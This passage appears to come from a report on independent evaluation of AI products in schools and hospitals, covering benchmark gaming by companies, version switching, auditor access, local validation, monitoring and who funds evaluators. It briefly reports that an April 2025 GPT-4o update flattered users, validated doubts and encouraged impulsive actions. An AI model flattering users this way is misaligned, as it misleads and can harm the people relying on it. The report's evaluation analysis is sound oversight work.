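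A Meta executive denied manipulating the results. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that this one had "Experimental" in its name. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Whatever Meta intended, anyone who chose Maverick because of its ranking got a different model from the one people had voted for.

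A company can also get an inflated score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on LMArena's main leaderboard, and 43 including those on its leaderboard for images. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points (one standard error). On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high.

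The simplest way for an evaluator to guard against a switch is to buy the product anonymously, as IIHS buys cars from dealers. If the company supplies a version before release, the evaluator can record the exact model, system prompt, filter settings and defaults, then repeat part of the test on the version customers receive. Suppose the early version responded well to 96% of 300 crisis messages and the released version to 88% of 300. If the two versions were equally good and the replies independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Brundage and colleagues include a more general form of this comparison at level 2, in which auditors use statistical signatures to check that the model they audited is the one in use.

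A company can show that its system prompt hasn't changed without revealing it. The company can give the evaluator a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the prompt that would almost certainly be different if even one comma moved. The evaluator would need to see the company compute the code from the prompt in the live product, because the company could otherwise change the prompt and keep sending the old code.

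Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor" adjustments to a model between the final safety tests and release, and that its published summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they released the same version they had tested. Google's changes may have been harmless, but customers could not judge changes that the summary left out.

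### Why companies refuse, and what evaluators can offer

Companies have four respectable reasons to refuse access: users' privacy, trade secrets, security and cost. Each has at least a partial remedy.

Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing usage records, because children tell chatbots things they would not tell a stranger. The usual remedy is to remove names, addresses and schools from a random sample of conversations. That may not be enough, since a message from "the only twins in Year 7" identifies two children without naming them. The evaluator could read the sample in a secure room and take away only the totals. With a small sample, the evaluator would find common problems but not rare ones. To be 95% confident that dangerous replies occur in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, the evaluator would have to check about 30,000 conversations and find none.

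Nobody outside the company needs to read that many conversations. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors write tests using mock versions of a model and its data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. An evaluator of the homework chatbot could write a program that counts mishandled crises, try it on invented conversations, and have the company run it on the real records. The program would make mistakes, so someone with permission would need to read a few hundred real conversations to estimate how many it missed or wrongly flagged.

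Other industries already have procedures for protecting trade secrets. During mergers, companies use "clean rooms", where a small team examines confidential documents and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. AI auditors could likewise work at the company's offices, on its computers, under contracts that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site. Inspectors can therefore work amid dangerous secrets, but governments accept those inspections under treaties, whereas AI companies can mostly still refuse outside evaluation.

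Security is a serious concern for model weights because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses remotely. Some results could still help an outsider reconstruct the model, so the two sides need someone neutral to settle disputes over particular requests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but Brundage and colleagues say they tried it only on small systems that customers do not use. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, according to Casper and colleagues, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

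Evaluators also need to keep their test messages out of companies' training data. Google DeepMind says it does not log or retain outside testers' messages before release, and OpenAI offers the same on request when technically possible.

A small company has a stronger case than a large one for objecting that outside evaluation takes too much staff time. The homework company may have nobody who can spend a month answering an auditor's questions. It could prepare one standard package containing its system prompt, filter settings, version history and complaint totals, and give it to every evaluator who signs the same confidentiality terms.

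When findings are dangerous, evaluators can release them in stages. If a phrase makes the chatbot describe methods of self-harm, the evaluator should tell the company immediately and tell parents soon after that the flaw exists. The phrase can stay private until the company has fixed the problem. The evaluator should set a disclosure deadline at the start, because otherwise the company could delay disclosure by never finishing the fix. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for whole audits, in which the company's board and sometimes regulators receive the full report and the public receives a redacted version.

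### Enough time, and the right to publish

The two to three weeks that frontier developers allow may be too short even for a modest test of a product. Under the example standard for the homework chatbot, two people would each have to score 900 transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, each person would need 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work, before anyone had investigated a failure or written a report. Limits on how many messages testers may send can slow them further. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they set such limits for testers, although the limits are higher than those for the public.

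Testing after release removes the deadline, but children use the product while the evaluator works. A sensible compromise would be to test for the most serious harms before release and for everything else soon after.

An evaluator also needs to be able to publish unfavourable results. If a company can veto reports, buyers will see mostly favourable ones, even if every published word is true. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about models it has already released, but they need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. It also has the final say over what appears in its own safety documents. Google DeepMind likewise has the final say over the summaries it publishes of outside testers' findings.

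Company review doesn't always distort an evaluator's report. The evaluator METR published a report after OpenAI had reviewed it, and stated that the review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. Readers can give that statement some weight because METR made it publicly and has a reputation to lose, but they have no similar assurance about a report that was never published.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, argue that an evaluator who has access but no control is not independent. They cite the AEF-1 standard, which requires an independent evaluator to have adequate access, computing power and time, and to control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how its results are presented. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and rated those that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power, funding or access to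 models as partially independent at most. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running the models.

Someone who tests products for schools can be dependent in the same way. An evaluator that relies on free developer access, which the company can cancel at any time, may soften a harsh finding without being asked. The access agreement could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing the same access for a repeat test, whatever the first result. It could also give the company two weeks to correct factual errors and mark genuine secrets, and require the published report to show where the company removed something.

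## Does a good result hold in a real classroom or clinic, and after an update?

An outside evaluator tests one version of a product with one group of people. The school that buys the homework chatbot will use it with other children, perhaps in noisier rooms and with busier teachers, and the small company will keep changing it. A good result may not hold in the new setting or after an update.

### The US evidence tiers

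The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal schools law in the United States, sorts the evidence for education programmes into four tiers.

| Tier | What the maker needs | What else could explain a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Strong | A randomised trial with a significant positive result | Chance, or unusual support from the researchers |
| 2: Moderate | A comparison of users with similar non-users, with a significant positive result | Keener teachers or families chose the product |
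| 3: Promising | A link between use and better results, after adjusting for some differences | Stronger pupils used it more |
| 4: Rationale | A research-based argument that the product should work | There may be no result to explain yet |

Companies have started to advertise these tiers for their AI products. A study hosted on Coursemojo's website (2025) claims Tier 2 for the company's reading and writing tool. That tier required at least 350 pupils at several sites. SchoolAI reached Tier 3 with a one-time survey in which 87% of regular users said they understood their classwork, compared with 68% of other pupils. The company acknowledges that the survey doesn't prove cause. Pupils who understand their classwork may like using the tool more. AI tutors can be tested more rigorously than this. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* describes the British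 company's plan for a randomised trial of its tutor in American schools, designed to meet Tier 1.

A tier describes a study's design, so a Tier 1 product may help pupils less than a Tier 2 product. The tier also depends on the buyer. Under the US Department of Education's 2016 guidance on the law, a Tier 1 study should include both pupils and settings like the buyer's, and a Tier 2 study should include one or the other. A badge earned in Tennessee may therefore be weaker evidence for a rural New Mexico school where most pupils are learning English, although the company's website shows the same badge to every buyer.

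### Few studies from American schools

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford review, covered 818 papers on AI and education. It found only 20 with strong evidence that AI had caused a change in what students or teachers did. Fourteen of the 20 were about tools for students, and none of those studies took place in an American school.

*Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), from Accelerate, a nonprofit that funds research on tutoring and classroom technology, slightly overstates the case in saying that none of the 20 studies came from American schools. A few of the studies of tools for teachers and tutors came from the United States, including a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils.

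The March figures are also out of date. In a November update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) raised the total to 52 papers, including five studies of student tools in American schools. The largest randomised trial among the five followed 6,997 pupils aged about 11 to 14 who practised maths on a computer. Those with an AI tutor answered fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test.

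The new studies also show that a result from one group of students can fail to hold for another. In the Turkish experiment, high school students learned more from a tutor that gave hints than from a chatbot that gave answers. But in a 2026 trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer with an explanation scored higher than those who first got encouragement and hints. Both results could be right, since the Americans were adults recruited through a website that pays research participants, while the Turkish teenagers were practising for a school exam. The homework chatbot's pupils are younger than either group.

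Coursemojo has had a better test of whether its results hold in different places. Sixth graders who used it scored higher on the state reading tests in both Tennessee and Texas, according to Walker and colleagues' summary of the two studies. A second test in Texas showed no significant difference. Neither study assigned pupils at random, so keener schools or teachers could explain some of the gain in both states. Still, a buyer in a third state learns more from two separate districts than from one large one.

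### Old evidence for new features

Most products have much less supporting evidence. EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews school curriculum materials, examined what ten American education companies publish about their AI. Its report, *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), found only one company that cited third-party evidence on how its AI tool affected students' results.

Several of the others cited research done on a product before they added AI to it. Sometimes this research appeared on the page that advertised the AI version. For example, a reading programme may have done well in a 2019 trial because it gave children carefully ordered passages. If a new feature writes passages on request, the children may no longer get them in that order, and the 2019 result would be a poor guide to how well the programme works now.

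EdReports chose the ten companies to represent different sizes and types, and used only public material. Some companies may have unpublished evidence, and one in ten is at best a rough guide to the market. But a school choosing a product usually has only the public material too.

Outside reviewers have also moved away from assessing whether products teach well. In January 2026, Common Sense Media paused its ratings of education products' learning potential, which covered more than 2,800 products, to concentrate on AI risks. This was a reasonable use of limited staff, given how fast children were taking up chatbots, but it left schools with one fewer source on product quality.

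### The first results from Accelerate

Accelerate is trying to fill this gap. In the 2025–26 school year it commissioned studies of AI tools that together followed about 21,000 students in fourteen states, and it has promised to publish every result, including disappointing ones. Two had appeared by the end of November 2026.

| | LitLab | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Listens to children read aloud and scores them | Tutors pupils in maths by text, drawing and speech |
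| Where | Nine elementary schools in one Arkansas district | Middle schools in Deer Valley, Arizona |
| Pupils | 410, aged about 5 to 8 | About 6,000, aged about 11 to 14 |
| Compared | Users and similar pupils in other classrooms | Regular users and similar pupils who used it less or not at all |
| Difference in test scores | 0.38 standard deviations | 0.11 standard deviations |
| Accelerate's conversion | Two to three extra months of learning | About three extra months |

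A gain of 0.38 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 65th percentile, while a gain of 0.11 would reach only the 54th. Yet the smaller gain converts to at least as many months of learning, probably because young children's reading improves so quickly in a normal year that a large gain equals only a few months of progress. A school that compared the two products by months of learning would miss the difference in how far each moves a pupil within the class.

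The LitLab result probably overstates the tool's benefit. According to Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026), studies of reading technology find an average gain of about 0.16, and LitLab's pupils used it for only about half the planned time. The teachers had volunteered and may have been better than average. The only autumn reading score sorted children into two groups, "ready" and "at risk", so the researchers could not match pupils closely on how well they already read.

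The researchers had also planned to use scores on particular reading skills, but switched to the overall test score to combine year groups. All nine results on the original measures were positive, but none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers wrote that the headline result "warrants scrutiny before it warrants confidence". The gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.60, and a sensible buyer would plan on the lower end.

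The comparison for Goblins is weaker because regular users, who solved at least two problems a week, may be more motivated than their classmates. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial to settle the matter. She contrasts Goblins with an AI assistant that the same lead researcher tested at the University of Maryland, where 15 of 30 professors, chosen at random, added it to their courses. Access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, according to the AI Hub for Education, which runs Stanford's research repository. The products and students differed too much for a direct comparison, but a school can't assume from Goblins' result that AI tutors in general are harmless.

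EDSI, the Maryland research centre that evaluated Goblins, says more findings are due in late 2026 and early 2027. These may make AI tools as a group look better than they are, because Accelerate chose companies already working in schools, and each company agreed to publication before it knew the outcome. A company that doubted its own product would have had good reason not to take part.

### The same tool in two districts

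Even an effective product can have little effect in a school that rarely uses it. Bronson (2026) reports in *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us* that 28% of eligible students in a North Carolina district used one of Accelerate's literacy tools, compared with 52% in a Georgia district. In a charter school network, use of a maths tutor ranged from 0.7 to 5.6 days a week across schools. Bronson, who directs learning programmes at Accelerate, writes that schools with high use had built the tool into the school day and provided an adult to help teachers.

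The effect on a whole district is roughly

average gain = share of pupils who use the tool × average gain among users

If users gain 0.10 standard deviations, the average gain is 0.028 in the first district and 0.052 in the second. If both districts pay for every pupil, the first pays nearly twice as much for the same amount of learning. An evaluator who reports only the gain among users would hide this difference.

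Local conditions can also affect what the AI does. LitLab's scores differed from the average of two human raters' scores by 6.7%, while the raters differed from each other by 3.1%. Accelerate warns that a low score might reflect a soft voice or a noisy room rather than poor reading. A test in a quiet library would not show how often that happens in a class of 25 six-year-olds.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

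The best-known case of a good result failing to hold in a new setting comes from hospitals and predates chatbots. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, which supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals, built a model that used patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis. It developed the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

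In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random scoring would give 50%. The model's result was 63%, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documents.

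At the alert level the team examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. However, only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight of them to find each case.

Part of the gap may come from how each side decided who had sepsis. Epic also objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model to their own patients before using it. That objection to the test is fair, but it implies that a score from three other health systems was never enough to show how well the model would work at a new hospital. In October 2022, STAT, a health news site, reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

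A model can disappoint in a new hospital even if it recognises sepsis equally well there. The share of alerts that are correct is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*))

where *s* is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, *c* is the share of other patients that it correctly leaves alone, and *p* is how common sepsis is. In Michigan, *s* was 33%, *c* was 83% and *p* was 6.6%, which gives 12%. In a hospital where sepsis occurs in only 2% of stays, the same model would be right in about 4% of its alerts. Staff would check 26 patients to find one case and might well stop checking.

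### Testing at each site, again and again

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly. Hospitals used to treat validation at one or two outside sites as final proof that a model works. The paper rejects this because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and habits, and each one changes over time. A good result in Michigan is then only weak evidence about Arizona, or about Michigan three years later.

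A hospital can check this without putting patients at risk by first running the model silently, so that staff don't see the alerts, and then comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients. If the results are good enough, it chooses an alert level its nurses can cope with, switches the alerts on and repeats the comparison every few months. These later comparisons are harder to interpret because a successful alert leads to early treatment, which may prevent the outcome the model predicted.

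A school could likewise try the homework chatbot in a few classes first. Walker and colleagues advise education leaders to test whether a tool serves the purpose they bought it for in the setting where they will use it.

### Small hospitals and districts

The obvious objection to silent trials is cost. A clinic with no data scientist can't run one, and the Joint Commission's certificate doesn't include one, because it leaves the testing of tools to the hospital.

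A small site also has too few cases, a problem that money would not solve. A hospital needs about 100 sepsis cases to measure the share that a model catches, give or take 10 percentage points. The Michigan hospital saw that many in about two weeks. A rural hospital with 20 cases a year would need five years, and by then the model would have changed.

Schools have the same difficulty. A researcher needs about 600 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, the average for reading technology. Reliable test scores from before the trial would reduce that number, but pupils in the same class tend to resemble one another, which would raise it. A district with 200 twelve-year-olds would probably find no clear difference even if the chatbot worked, and might wrongly drop it.

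Recurring local validation is therefore right for large hospitals and districts but can't be a rule for everyone. Small ones could pool their results. Perhaps 30 rural hospitals could run the same test and send their counts to one analyst. Each site would still need to check things that don't require many cases, such as whether the alert reaches a nurse who is on duty or whether a child's account has the child settings.

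Organising shared testing has proved difficult. In late 2023, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an alliance of health systems and technology companies, proposed a national network of independent testing laboratories. It has since dropped the plan, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The article quotes an executive who had worked closely with the coalition as saying it had "thus far failed to deliver". The network run from Duke University that helps smaller health organisations is a more modest attempt at shared testing. In schools, Bronson reports, Accelerate's researchers struggled most with data-sharing agreements, ethics reviews and getting partners to cooperate. A state could remove some of these obstacles by writing one standard data agreement for all its districts.

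### State sandboxes and Utah's AI prescriptions

Some states now run their own tests in sandboxes. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* defines a sandbox as a programme that lets a company try out an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes for uses the law would otherwise prohibit.

CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, supports AI regulatory sandboxes, but Fierce Healthcare's *Health AI leaders split on utility of AI regulatory sandboxes* reports that others in the field disagree about how useful they are. Anderson told Hughes (2026) in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that the main obstacle for health AI is a lack of proof that the tools work, not a lack of policy.

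Regulators have also not decided how much proof is enough. Anderson asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and said nobody knew (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). High accuracy alone also doesn't show that an algorithm can detect sepsis, because a program that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate on the Michigan patients.

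Utah has gone furthest in using AI for prescriptions. In one pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, though a licensed practitioner still authorises every request. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. For instance, a patient's latest blood test might show that the dose should change.

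A second pilot, which began in October 2026, lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how the supervision loosens.

| Patients | What a physician does | If reviewers find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% by the 100th patient |
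| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% by the 500th patient |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column is calculated at 95% confidence, and it shows why the plan suits acne creams. An error rate just under 0.6% might be tolerable when the usual harm is irritated skin. For a blood thinner, the same rate could mean nearly six dangerous prescriptions in every 1,000. A state would need thousands of reviewed cases before it relaxed supervision of such a drug. The reviewing physician may also miss harms that appear only weeks later, so the pilot needs to follow up with patients as well as check their prescriptions.

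A plan like this gives the AI more freedom as its record gets longer. If the company replaces the model after the 400th patient, that record belongs to the old model, and a cautious regulator would restart at least part of the count.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI products can change quickly while keeping the same name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT had started to praise almost anything they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

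The cause was a change in training. Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures. OpenAI had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main measure that limited flattery.

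Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

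An outside rating of ChatGPT from the week before would have been wrong by that weekend, and a parent would have seen no sign of this on the screen. A one-day retest every three months would have had only about a 4% chance of catching the faulty version, which was in full use for about four days.

A homework chatbot that used GPT-4o might have avoided the update. Developers who build on a supplier's model can often choose a dated version that stays the same until the supplier retires it, whereas ChatGPT's users got the update automatically. But the small company behind the chatbot can cause a similar problem if it adds "always be encouraging" to the system prompt, because the chatbot may then start to congratulate children on wrong answers.

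Results can also get worse without any change to the product. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts because Covid had changed its mix of patients and the same software was now giving too many false alarms, as Finlayson and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

### Labels, triggers and expiry dates

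The first remedy is a version label that changes whenever the product's behaviour might change. It should cover the model, system prompt, filters and default settings, because a change to any of them can invalidate a test. Schools are far from having such a label. EdReports found that none of the tutoring and writing tool companies in its sample clearly stated on their websites which model they use. In *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026), EdReports' chief academic officer, Courtney Allison, says that behind-the-scenes updates make it hard for schools to be sure a product works.

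With a label in place, a shared standard can specify which changes require a new test. Repeating every test after each small edit would be wasteful, so the amount of testing should depend on what changed.

| Change | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|
| New model, or further training of the old one | The whole test, since any behaviour may have changed |
| Edited system prompt | The most serious harms, and whatever the edit was about |
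| New or adjusted filter | Crisis messages, and harmless messages that it might block |
| New default or age setting | What a child with a new account sees, including alerts to parents |
| A new group of users, such as younger pupils | A local trial with that group |
| No announced change for a year | A fresh sample from every part of the test |

Strict triggers for retesting could delay urgent safety fixes. If a company discovers that its chatbot is recommending a dangerous diet, it should fix the problem the same day, but a rule that required a retest first would leave children exposed for weeks. The standard could allow these fixes immediately and require the retest soon afterwards. It could also require companies to keep the last tested version ready so that they can restore it, as OpenAI did.

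An expiry date limits how long a rating can outlast a change that nobody announced. Twelve months is a long time for a chatbot, since OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within its first year. But a study of learning takes much longer than a test of a chatbot's replies. LitLab's pupils finished using it in April 2026, and Accelerate published the result in November. A learning rating that expired six months after the pupils finished would have lapsed before it was published. A standard could give learning results a later expiry date than tests of replies, provided the features that seem to produce the learning are still there.

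Faster trials would also help, and Google DeepMind (2026) has released a guide to running local ones that keep pace with changes in AI. Its own eight-week trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone found a gain in maths of 0.26 standard deviations. Google makes the product it tested, so others should repeat the trial. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the gain lasts.

### Watching the product in use

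Continuous monitoring could have caught the GPT-4o update if it had included a test for flattery. Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot the same 200 questions every day, each containing a mistake the chatbot should correct. The chatbot normally goes along with the mistake in 10% of its replies, and the evaluator investigates whenever it does so in at least 34 of the 200. If the replies are independent, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every two years. If an update raised the true rate to 25%, the alarm would almost certainly go off on the first day.

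The evaluator would need to replace some of the questions regularly to stop the company from training the product on them. Even then, the questions would reveal only the faults they cover, and evaluators have to rely on users' reports for the rest.

ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, opened its error-reporting network to problems with AI in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Pooling reports is particularly useful for rare errors. If an AI tool that drafts doctors' notes left out a serious allergy once in 50,000 notes, a hospital that produces 5,000 notes a year would see this about once a decade and probably treat it as a fluke. A hundred such hospitals would together see about ten cases a year, and even if staff reported only a third of them, someone reading the reports could notice the pattern.

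Reports can't show how often a tool fails, because busy staff don't report every error and can't report the ones they miss. Reports are also easy to misread without figures on how much each version is used. Nine reports about version 4.2 of the note-taking tool and one about version 4.1 would be little evidence of a bad update if nine out of ten notes came from version 4.2.

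## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Testing a product before sale, repeating the test after updates and collecting reports from users all cost money, and the product's maker is often the easiest party to charge. If the maker also chooses the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Suppose the homework chatbot's maker pays $50,000 a year for testing. An evaluator that fails the chatbot may lose next year's fee, and other makers may hear about the result and hire a different evaluator.

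A company that chooses its own evaluator can get a flattering result even if every evaluator is honest. Five honest evaluators would score the same chatbot differently, because they would write different test conversations and disagree about some replies. If their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the company hires the most lenient of the five, the chatbot will score about 6 points higher on average than with an evaluator picked at random.

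### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this conflict took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required factories likely to pollute heavily to file a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

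Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution board to try a different system. They took 473 plants, left about half under the old rules and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
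- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks at the same plants found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

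The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less common. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The pollution board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

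The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in honesty. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are given less weight. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network the four economists belong to, reports that plants cut air and water pollution by 28%, but the paper itself found a clear reduction only in water pollution.

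The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

In 2015 the pollution board began assigning auditors at random across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. An AI company could likewise pay for its own test, as long as it had no say in who did the work or how much they earned.

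*The plumbing of third party audits*, a 2017 blog post, doubts that weak public agencies could run the full system, noting that keen research staff supervised the back-checks. It argues that evidence on a simpler, single audit would have been more useful. The criticism is reasonable. J-PAL describes random assignment and fixed fees in the statewide scheme but doesn't mention back-checks, and it gives no results.

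### What would carry over to AI?

A central fund and a flat fee would be the easiest parts to copy. The fee has to cover the cost of the test, or evaluators will save money by running fewer conversations.

Random assignment needs several qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a state looking for teams that can test a maths tutor for children might find three. Choosing randomly among three would still stop the maker from picking the most lenient. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a complicated product works, so each assignment could last two or three years.

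Back-checks could be cheaper for AI than for factories, because a second team can rescore saved transcripts without a site visit. The second team should also run some new conversations, in case the first team chose easy ones. In Gujarat, the typical back-check came ten days after the audit. A chatbot may change in that time, so both teams would need access to the same version.

The penalty for a lenient report has to be large if checks are rare. If an evaluator gains *g* by being lenient, a back-check happens with probability *p*, and the evaluator loses *L* when caught, honesty pays when

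*pL* > *g*

If an evaluator gains $50,000 by being lenient and faces a 20% chance of a back-check, the penalty must exceed $250,000 to make leniency unprofitable on average. A fine that large could bankrupt a small evaluator, but removal from the list of approved evaluators might cost it as much in lost work. This calculation assumes that a back-check always catches leniency. If it doesn't, the penalty would have to be larger.

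Paying evaluators for accuracy, as checked by a second team, would be harder to copy. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar pollution readings, but two psychologists may disagree about whether a chatbot was too affectionate towards a lonely thirteen-year-old. Evaluators who earned more for agreeing with the second team would have a reason to leave out an unusual harm that it might miss. Bonuses could safely depend on getting plain facts right, such as whether a reply contained a working helpline number.

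Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Even so, about three in ten plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year. An AI company that faces no penalty and no loss of sales could ignore an honest report.

### Who pays, who picks and who publishes?

Evaluators can get money from several sources, and each creates a different problem.

| Who pays | Who would usually pick the evaluator | Who would usually control publication | Main weakness |
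|---|---|---|---|
| The product's maker | The maker | The maker, or both under a contract | The evaluator needs to please its client |
| Insurers | A testing body that insurers fund | The testing body | Insurers may ignore harms they don't pay for |
| Philanthropists | The evaluator chooses its own work | The evaluator | Donors can leave, and some have ties to makers |
| An industry consortium | The consortium | The consortium | Large members may favour tests that suit their products |
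| A pool of buyers | The schools or hospitals in the pool | The pool | Buyers who pay nothing can still use the results |
| Taxpayers | A government agency | The agency | Politicians may interfere |

Insurers fund the crash tests run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and they have good reason to want accurate results because they pay when people get hurt. Brundage and colleagues think insurers would be natural funders of AI audits for the same reason. But insurers lack this incentive when a failure doesn't lead to a claim, such as when a child fails to learn algebra. They might fund tests for self-harm if their policies covered the resulting lawsuits, but that coverage is uncertain because some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks.

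A pool of buyers would have the right interests, because schools want to know whether a chatbot is safe and whether it teaches. It could also be cheap, since an annual testing budget of $20 million comes to about 40 cents for each of the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools. But a district can read published results without paying for them. A district with 1% of the country's pupils gets about 1% of the benefit from whatever it contributes, so most districts would be tempted to let others pay. A state could solve this by contributing on behalf of all its districts.

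Industry money can also pay for the measures that evaluators use. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network that works on AI and children's rights, to help develop shared tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children (OpenAI, *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). These tools could be very useful, but a flawed measure would affect every rating that relied on it, so the researchers rather than the company need to decide what to measure.

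Public funding removes commercial conflicts of interest but can create political ones. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an AI testing centre within the US Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. An official who wanted to help a favoured company or punish an unfriendly one could do a lot of damage by delaying a report. A public evaluator could guard against this with a fixed publication date and a director whom politicians can't easily dismiss.

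Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these sources over the others because there is so little evidence on how they compare. The Gujarat experiment provides some of that evidence, and it suggests a mixed arrangement in which makers pay a fixed charge into a fund, an independent body assigns the evaluator, and the evaluator publishes whatever it finds.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute's donors

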